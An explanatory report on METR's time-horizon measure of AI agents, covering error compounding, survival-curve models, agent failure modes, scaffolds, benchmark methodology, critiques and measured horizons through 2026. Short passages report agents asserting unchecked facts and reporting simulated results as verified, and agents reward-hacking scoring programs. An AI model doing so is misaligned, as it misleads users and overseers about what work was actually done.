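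Sinha and colleagues tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If it had succeeded 99% of the time on each turn, it would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones could already complete a single turn.

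Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's record of its earlier answers with an invented one containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on the 100th turn. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the record had no errors, so length alone does some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with a long, error-free record, but they too did worse when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

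Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues gave models several words at once and required the right sum at least 80% of the time, those that answered directly could handle no more than six words. With reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

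A few lines of code would do these sums perfectly, and Sinha and colleagues accept that success here doesn't guarantee success on long real tasks. But the experiment is good evidence that a model can fail a long task even when it has every skill the short version tests. Self-conditioning is probably less of a problem for today's leading models because they reason before they act, although Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on three more realistic benchmarks.

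### The half-life model

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, therefore counts time instead. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. Success then declines in the way that a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, h. The chance of completing a task of length t is

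*S(t) = 2^(−t/h)*

If an agent has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, and the days are independent, it has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day job.

The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

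Ord's proposal matched METR's results fairly well when he made it. The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord judged that his curves fitted about as well as METR's with one adjustable number per model instead of two, but he ran no formal comparison.

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the constant-failure-rate model much less well. From its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes, which is 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Under the same model, an agent with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes should have a half-life of 84 minutes and complete only about 9% of tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. Opus 4.5's success rate falls early and then declines more slowly than a constant failure rate allows.

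Some of this may be noise. METR's announcement, reproduced on the forum page *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon. At the bottom of that range, the ratio would be about 0.25, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A commenter there also noticed that Opus 4.5 had, oddly, solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours but about half of those lasting 4 to 16 hours.

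### What a longer tail could mean

One possibility is that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive:

*S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)*

Here s sets the time scale, and κ (kappa) sets how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. On this reading, people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while AI agents keep making mistakes throughout.

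Hamilton's analysis persuaded Ord to give up the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Ord had expected an unusually low κ for Opus 4.5, since that would explain the gap between its two horizons. Hamilton's estimate was instead close to those for other models, and Ord said he was puzzled.

A long tail can also appear when the risk never changes within any task, as Ord had noted in a footnote to his original paper. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour:

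| Task length | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | All tasks | Prediction from a single constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 96% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 8% |

The last column projects the one-hour success rate to longer tasks, assuming a constant risk of failure. Nearly all the successes on eight-hour tasks are on the easy kind, so someone who saw only the combined results would wrongly conclude that the agent gets more dependable as it works.

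Differences between tasks probably explain part of Opus 4.5's result. If an agent really succeeds more often on 4-to-16-hour tasks than on 2-to-4-hour ones, the two groups must differ in something besides length, because extra minutes can only add risk, however the risk per minute varies. According to the same commenter, the 2-to-4-hour group was mostly cybersecurity tasks.

METR's method of calculating horizons can also widen the gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons. METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results, and a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had solved every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, so failures on very easy tasks account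 for part of the measured gap.

Zhao (2026) gives a more basic reply to Hamilton and Ord in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proving that curves of the kinds they and METR use cannot rule out a risk that rises within each task, however good the data. But running the same task twice can help show how the risk changes. If the risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk falls, the second hour of the long attempt is safer than a fresh start, so the long attempt should be more likely to succeed than the two short attempts are to both succeed.

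In METR's data, Zhao found no model for which this comparison clearly showed a falling risk. In METR's older set of results, it pointed towards a rising risk for all five leading models. The evidence for a rising risk was weaker in the newer set, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same spread of difficulty, which cannot be confirmed from the data. A rising risk could therefore mean only that long tasks are harder for an AI than their human times suggest.

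So the long tail does not show that agents are good at recovering from mistakes, although a falling risk of failure might suggest it. Performance at high success rates is also very uncertain. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the kind of curve METR uses, and both fit the data about equally well. For payroll, or anything else that has to be right nearly every time, a test of this size can't show how long a task is safe to hand over.

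### Minutes and hours: single steps, tools and recovery

Errors compound over a long task, so long tasks would be harder even if they only required more of the same work as short ones. They also tend to require abilities that short tasks don't. The lengths below are only a rough guide to those abilities, since a ten-minute task can depend on local knowledge and a month's work can be repetitive.

Tasks of a few minutes mostly test whether a system can recall the relevant facts and perform one or two steps correctly, which older models often couldn't do. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of 31 failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at the parts of tasks that required logical reasoning or writing code.

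Basic failures like these can also make longer tasks fail. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and traced 26% of them to a fabrication. In these runs, an agent asserted a fact it had never looked up, reported a check it had never made, or gave a tool a placeholder such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" instead of a real key.

Tasks that take several hours usually require many tool calls, some of which will go wrong. The agent has to notice the problem, find its cause and change its approach. In Kwa and colleagues' transcripts, the early GPT-4 was more prone to repeating failed actions than the later model, which was markedly better at adapting. Both still struggled when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to search for relevant information.

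Agents recovered poorly from mistakes in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. In 72% of these runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents, tools or checkers flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief, so they soon got stuck again.

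This is good evidence that failed recovery can ruin a run, but it does not show how often agents recover. The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any in which an agent fully repaired its mistakes and succeeded. An AI model also annotated the runs, and no human has checked a sample of its work. However, in the runs that already had human labels for where errors began, the model's answer was within one step of the label 59% of the time.

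Wang and colleagues also found that errors typically began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. This may not support Hamilton's falling risk, because the annotation rules required marking the earliest mistake that led to the failure, and an early mistake can itself make a run longer, as when an agent spends most of its time waiting for a reply that never comes.

### Days and months: memory, local knowledge and goals

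A model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's record of several days' work may outgrow that window, so some information has to be kept in another form, such as notes, files or summaries. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that people often confuse: a long horizon is a property of the task, a long context of the model, and long-term memory of the whole system. An agent with a small window can finish a long task if its scaffold keeps good summaries, and an agent may begin each day with no record of the day before even if its window is huge.

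Backlund and Petersson designed the test *Vending-Bench* (2025) to isolate this kind of persistence. An agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is very simple, but the runs are over 20 million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). Performance often deteriorated over time. According to Wang and colleagues, every model tested had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a loop.

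An agent can forget an order that is still in its context window. In 41 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the agent's input contained evidence against the mistake, but the agent never mentioned it. A larger window would not have helped in those runs, because the agent needed to connect old information with what it was doing now.

A successor, Vending-Bench 2, covers a simulated year, and other tests have agents run a supermarket or several online stores, according to *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a vending test with several sites. A simulated year isn't a year-long task in METR's sense, since a person might need only a few minutes a day to run a vending machine. But as in long tasks, a decision made today can cause trouble weeks later. *AutoVend* also points out that it is difficult to tell from a final bank balance why an agent failed, so results like these are hard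 to trace to a particular missing ability.

Some work has no natural end, a condition that Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) call persistence in *Work Agents*. A tested software patch is finished on delivery, but other work stays open because someone must approve it or a later event may force a change. While it waits, the agent must keep track of what it is still responsible for. *Work Agents* treats openness, meaning how much the agent must discover for itself before and during the work, as a separate condition, so a long job can be high in persistence and low in openness, or the reverse.

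Openness matters most in work that lasts for months, because much of what a worker needs to know isn't written down. A new employee learns which tests nobody trusts, why the code has a strange workaround, and whom to ask about the billing system. Kwa and colleagues found a sign that agents lack this knowledge when they tested agents on the METR repairs that took contractors much longer than staff. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than predicted from the staff's times.

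An agent could close that gap by learning on the job, as contractors do when they stay. GPT-5's score of zero for retaining new information across sessions suggests that a model alone would start each day without what it had learned the day before. Sinha and colleagues also note that their models got worse as they repeated a task, whereas people usually improve with practice. This evidence is less direct, because neither result comes from observing an agent try to hold a job for months.

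Choosing among goals is the hardest of these abilities to test, because a test normally sets the goal. The AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless are one example of failure here, since designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring. The failed runs in Wang and colleagues' sample provide little evidence about this ability, because they involved no people who might disagree or change their minds. METR's suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, so claims about what month-long work requires rest on how human jobs work and on failures in much shorter tasks.

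### Abilities supplied by scaffolds and teams

Some of these abilities can come from outside the model. A file of notes can serve as memory, a set of automated tests can catch errors, and a second agent can review the work of the first. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey of 1,547 papers that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They consider it an open problem to measure how much of the ability belongs to the model.

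One example is self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues weakened the effect by removing earlier answers from what the model saw, while asking the model to check its own answers did not eliminate it. A scaffold could therefore limit the effect in a way the model failed to when asked, and anyone looking only at the final success rate would credit the model with resisting its own mistakes.

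Scaffolds can also make a model look worse. By scanning the raw records, Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed the program in 26 of 58 runs by one multi-agent system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The original human labelers blamed most of these failures on agents that had nothing to do with the crash.

Whether a team of agents helps depends partly on how the risk of failure changes during a task, which is unsettled. The forum post *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that dividing a long plan among agents is worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again in the risky early phase. That follows only if the risk falls as an agent works. If the risk is constant, dividing the task makes no difference. If it rises because an agent's own errors mislead it, handing over to a fresh agent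 should help. Zhao's results leave all three possible, so the post's conclusion is premature.

Retrying also has limits, because an agent that has failed once is likely to fail again. Zhao notes that in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. A team of identical agents may also share a blind spot, so a reviewer with a different view of the work looks more promising. Wang and colleagues' annotations suggest that an independent judge could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, but nobody has rerun them with such a judge.

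Whether an ability comes from the model or the scaffold matters little to someone deciding what to delegate, provided they use the same combination, but it matters a great deal when inferring the model's own capability from task length. If engineers wrote the notes template, checks and division of labour for one kind of project, part of the success is theirs and may not carry over to projects without such preparation. If the model builds these aids itself from general-purpose tools, success is much stronger evidence of its own capability. Researchers could estimate the scaffold's contribution by giving the same model the same tasks in several scaffolds, including one with only basic tools. If a 16-hour horizon fell to one hour in the basic scaffold, the 16-hour figure would mostly reflect the engineering around the model.

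## How METR turns test results into a time horizon

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and runs an AI agent several times on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from how long a task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%. METR has changed some details since Kwa and colleagues introduced this method, but the steps are the same.

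### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three sources:

| Source | Tasks | Task length | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in software work, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning |
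| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Machine learning research, such as making a training script faster without changing what it does |

One HCAST task, just under an hour long, provides data files in two formats. The person or agent has to work out the conversion rules from these examples and write a program that applies them.

Kwa and colleagues wrote the short SWAA questions because early models could do almost nothing else in the suite. GPT-3 scored 65% on SWAA but zero on HCAST and RE-Bench. With SWAA, the team could extend the trend back to 2019. They wrote the questions before trying any model on them, to avoid choosing ones that were easy or hard for particular models.

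A program scores every task automatically, which makes the test practical to repeat for each new model.

### Timing the baseliners

For HCAST, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as baseliners, the people whose work it times. They averaged about five years of experience and worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Witkin, quoting the HCAST paper, reports that 140 people took part and that METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for finishing quickly and successfully.

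METR employees answered the SWAA questions in a custom web app because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which would make up most of the measured time for a two-second question.

People had eight hours to get the best score they could on each RE-Bench task. METR therefore counts each task as eight hours long, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

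For the other tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary average does. The ordinary average would make task lengths about 25% longer, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors.

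METR discards people's failed attempts. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for discarding failures. Measuring how people's success rate on each task rises with time spent would take far more attempts, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or an interruption. The bonuses also encouraged people to guess, or to give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

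Discarding failed human attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in three hours and a third gives up after six, METR counts the task as three hours long. This would make AI systems look weaker than they are. The bias is probably worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

Kwa and colleagues applied the method they use for AI models to the human baseliners, counting their failed attempts, and got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. The team considers this figure artificially low, so a two-hour horizon does not show that a model has overtaken professional programmers.

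For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no successful attempts to use, so researchers estimated the length.

### Running and scoring the agents

Kwa and colleagues gave most models a simple scaffold that let them run Python code and shell commands and kept the record of their work within the context window. They ran each agent about eight times on each task. METR now does six runs per task.

METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. On tasks with a graded score, a run passes if it reaches the target METR set for the baseliners. Kwa and colleagues also tried giving partial credit, which raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from about one hour to nearly two. They preferred pass or fail because getting half marks on a task is usually easier than matching a human half the time.

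An agent can sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program to pass a task without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget to finish.

### Fitting the curve

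METR's curve relates the odds of success to task length. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. With lengths measured in doublings, the formula is

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)*

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b is the slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. Each doubling of task length reduces the log-odds of success by b.

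For each AI model separately, METR chooses the values of h and b that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. This curve has one more adjustable number than the half-life model, the slope, so the 80% horizon can be a different fraction of the 50% horizon for each AI model.

Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as building crosswords of different sizes. Kwa and colleagues weight each task in a family of n variants by 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

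### A worked example

METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and these two figures are enough to determine the curve.

1. **The slope.** 289 minutes is 10.7 times 27 minutes, or 3.42 doublings. Over that range the odds fall from 4 to 1 down to even, so their logarithm falls by ln 4, or 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 3.42 gives a slope of about 0.41 per doubling, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third.
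2. **Success on a 16-hour task.** 16 hours is 960 minutes, 1.73 doublings above the 50% horizon. The logarithm of the odds is −0.41 × 1.73, or about −0.7. That makes the odds roughly 1 to 2, a success rate of about 33%.
3. **The 99% horizon.** A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, and ln 99 is 4.6. Dividing by the slope gives 11.3 doublings, so the task has to be 289 minutes halved 11.3 times, which is about 7 seconds.

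| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The 7-second figure is almost certainly too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a weaker model, already passed essentially all the SWAA questions, which take people up to 30 seconds. The calculation extends the curve far beyond the tasks that mostly determine its slope, so small changes in the slope greatly change the result. If the 80% horizon had been 54 minutes instead of 27, the 99% horizon would have been 67 seconds, about ten times as long. An error of that size is quite possible, since METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models.

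METR therefore doesn't report 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

### Confidence intervals

METR estimates the uncertainty in a horizon with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on randomly resampled versions of the data. The program draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

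The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was so wide that, according to METR's note, the model's true time horizon could be 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. The note argues that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

The growth rate is less uncertain than any single horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's estimate, which has less effect on the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

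METR calculates these intervals as if every task length were exact, but the lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many that researchers overestimated or that baseliners happened to do slowly. This would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One attempt to correct for it suggests the horizons should be about 30% shorter, but METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

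### Time Horizon 1.1 and the March 2026 correction

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised version of the measure. METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and changed the wording or estimated length of 53 others, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has human completion times for only 5 and relies on estimates for the rest.

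METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This changed the results much less than the new tasks did. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, a difference that is small compared with its confidence interval. On the new tasks, its horizon was 320 minutes.

The new estimates mostly stayed within the old confidence intervals, but the changes made growth since 2023 look faster. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, and the doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The models had not changed, so a doubling time measured over a few years depends noticeably on which tasks are in the suite.

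The larger suite narrowed the intervals. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this suite as nearly saturated.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep slopes, a standard technique called regularisation, and this made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so a shallower curve that still fits those passes crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally lengthened 80% horizons.

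METR then tried other reasonable curves, and most of them shortened recent 50% horizons further, by up to 35%. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting used one slope for all models, which suggests that METR's data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each. Nearly all the alternative estimates fell within the published intervals, so they are a reason to treat the headline figures as somewhat high, but not to reject them.

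### Witkin on the baseliners

Witkin argues that METR's human times are worthless as a measure of how long tasks take people in general. By his estimate, METR has about three successful attempts per task, from a small group of people connected to its own staff. He adds that METR paid these people by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly. The bonus for speed went only to the fastest person on each task, and most people could not expect to win it.

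His complaint about the sample is fair. METR's times don't represent programmers in general, and most tasks have too few attempts to estimate their length precisely. One of the paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that the team made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive to make.

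The effect of the pay is less clear than Witkin suggests. Hourly pay may have slowed people down, but some gave up on hard tasks because they could earn more elsewhere. Their slow attempts were then missing from the data, which made those tasks look shorter.

METR's main defence is that errors in human completion times matter little for the growth rate, because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Witkin replies that the errors may be larger for long tasks. Specialists might finish the long tasks much faster than METR's baseliners did, but they could hardly finish the shortest ones any faster. In that case, true growth would be slower than METR's chart shows.

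This effect is smaller over longer periods. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds and the 110 minutes of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, are 11.7 doublings apart. If METR's long tasks really took a third of the recorded time and the times for its short tasks were correct, 10.1 doublings would remain, and the doubling time would rise from 207 days to about 240. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are only 2.3 doublings apart. If only Opus 4.5's horizon were three times too long, 0.7 of a doubling would remain.

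Witkin's objection therefore does little to weaken the evidence for the six-year trend, but it could seriously weaken claims that progress sped up in 2025. METR accepts this, noting that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a systematic error in the estimated times could distort the apparent acceleration.

Some of Witkin's evidence suggests that METR's method understates growth. He cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. He is right that this inflates the measured times. But a fixed delay of a few minutes inflates a ten-minute task proportionally much more than a ten-hour one, so removing it would make growth look faster.

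### Unrealistic tasks

Witkin also argues that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI can replace software engineers. Kwa and colleagues had tried to measure this problem by rating HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as mistakes that can't be undone, opponents who exploit weak play, and having no way to check an answer. The average task had 3.2, and none had more than 8. They thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

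For tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. No model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result.

The 30% figure overstates the effect of messiness, because the messier tasks also tended to be longer. Among tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half. This is good evidence that progress extended beyond the cleanest tasks. But we can't infer from it how fast AI is improving at work with 12 kinds of messiness, because the suite has no such tasks.

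Making a task messier can make it easier for AI. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of files, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the question vaguer. The time people needed, which is METR's measure of task length, rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the document said "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

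### Marcus and Davis on the 50% bar

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object that a 50% success rate is too low. Kwa and colleagues also measured 80% horizons and found that they doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as 50% horizons. Using the stricter threshold therefore barely changes the estimated rate of progress up to early 2025, but it matters to someone choosing which tasks to delegate, because the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

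The agreement between the two trends is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same curve, which has only two parameters. METR points out that getting better at very hard tasks can make the fitted curve shallower and lower a model's 80% horizon, even if the model has not become worse at anything. A commenter on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* who had built an alternative statistical model judged that 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

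METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but its task suite is too small to test this.

### Goel on how few tasks fix the estimate

Shashwat Goel objects in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that the original suite had too few tasks near the horizons of the best models. In 2025 those models had horizons of one to four hours, and the suite had only 14 tasks of that length, so passing one or two more of them could noticeably raise a model's measured horizon.

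Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes, because it failed every task of two to four hours and this pulled the curve down. There were only six of these longer tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model in that skill because it is dangerous. The HCAST paper also describes the tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar ones. Goel doesn't accuse any laboratory of training on such tasks to improve its place on the chart, but developers already have commercial reasons to train on programming and machine learning.

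Goel also suspected that the choice of curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR employee replied by fitting a differently shaped curve, and another commenter used a method that relies only on tasks close to the horizon. Both still found exponential growth, though with wider error bars. The employee attributed the trend to the fact that each doubling of task length covers roughly the same number of tasks in the suite, while models' overall scores have risen at a roughly steady rate.

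This answers the objection about the curve, but it also shows how much the choice of unit affects how large the progress looks. One commenter noted that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on the suite and GPT-5 about 70%, while METR's first estimates gave Opus 4.5 twice the time horizon. Both descriptions are valid, but reading the doubling as "twice as capable" gives a lot of weight to a few additional passed tasks.

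The later suite has the same weakness at its upper end. When METR recalculated its horizons using only private tasks, most 50% horizons moved by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of that drop came from excluding four RE-Bench tasks, which Opus 4.6 passed in 86% to 100% of runs and Opus 4.5 passed in 50% or fewer.

The same recalculation is relevant to Witkin's claim that models may have memorised answers. Witkin estimates that about a third of the original HCAST tasks have public solutions. METR counted fewer in the newer suite, 28 of 157, so its check may not have excluded every task that worries him. But most models' horizons did not fall clearly on the private tasks, as they should have if memorised answers were driving the results. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR attributes the RE-Bench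 results to the model's strength at optimisation.

Goel's argument is a strong reason not to rank two models with similar horizons or change a forecast because of one new data point. It is a much weaker objection to the trend since 2019, which draws on the whole range of task lengths.

### Which human's time

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same repairs. Witkin argues that a company deciding whether to replace an engineer should care about the engineer's time, not the contractor's. If the same ratio applied throughout the suite, Claude Opus 4.5's 289-minute time horizon would shrink to between 16 and 58 minutes of an experienced colleague's time.

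That range is probably too pessimistic, since it is based on four repairs and METR designed its suite tasks to need little background knowledge. But it shows why a company may find an agent much less useful than its horizon implies. One repair was to add simple comments to ten files. A maintainer took about five minutes and a contractor took 93, while agents failed in all of roughly 30 attempts.

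The growth rate can also depend on whose time is used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs with time estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's baseliners, who had no such preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes. On two repairs estimated at one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, within the estimated range.

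In this small sample, unfamiliarity with the code lengthened the short tasks much more than the long ones. When task lengths were based on the estimates for an engineer who knew the code, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the low estimates for easy repairs explain part of the difference. If so, timing people who know the code would make progress look faster, the opposite of what Witkin expects from using specialists.

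## What METR's measurements show, 2019 to 2026

GPT-2, the earliest model in METR's series, came out in February 2019 and had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6, released seven years later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, more than 20,000 times as long. The table covers the series from GPT-4 onwards and shows which values date from before METR corrected its curve fitting in March 2026.

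| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) | – | Before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes (3 to 10) | – | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour (32 minutes to 1 h 46 min) | 15 minutes | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 minutes | Before |
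| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 41 min (58 minutes to 2 h 50 min) | 20 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 27 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (14.5 before the correction) | About 1 hour | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours | After |
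| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is scored | – | After |

The 50% values for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's larger suite of January 2026. The 80% values for the same models come from the original suite, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours, while other accounts put it at about 3. The difference hardly matters, because reasonable alternative curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon.

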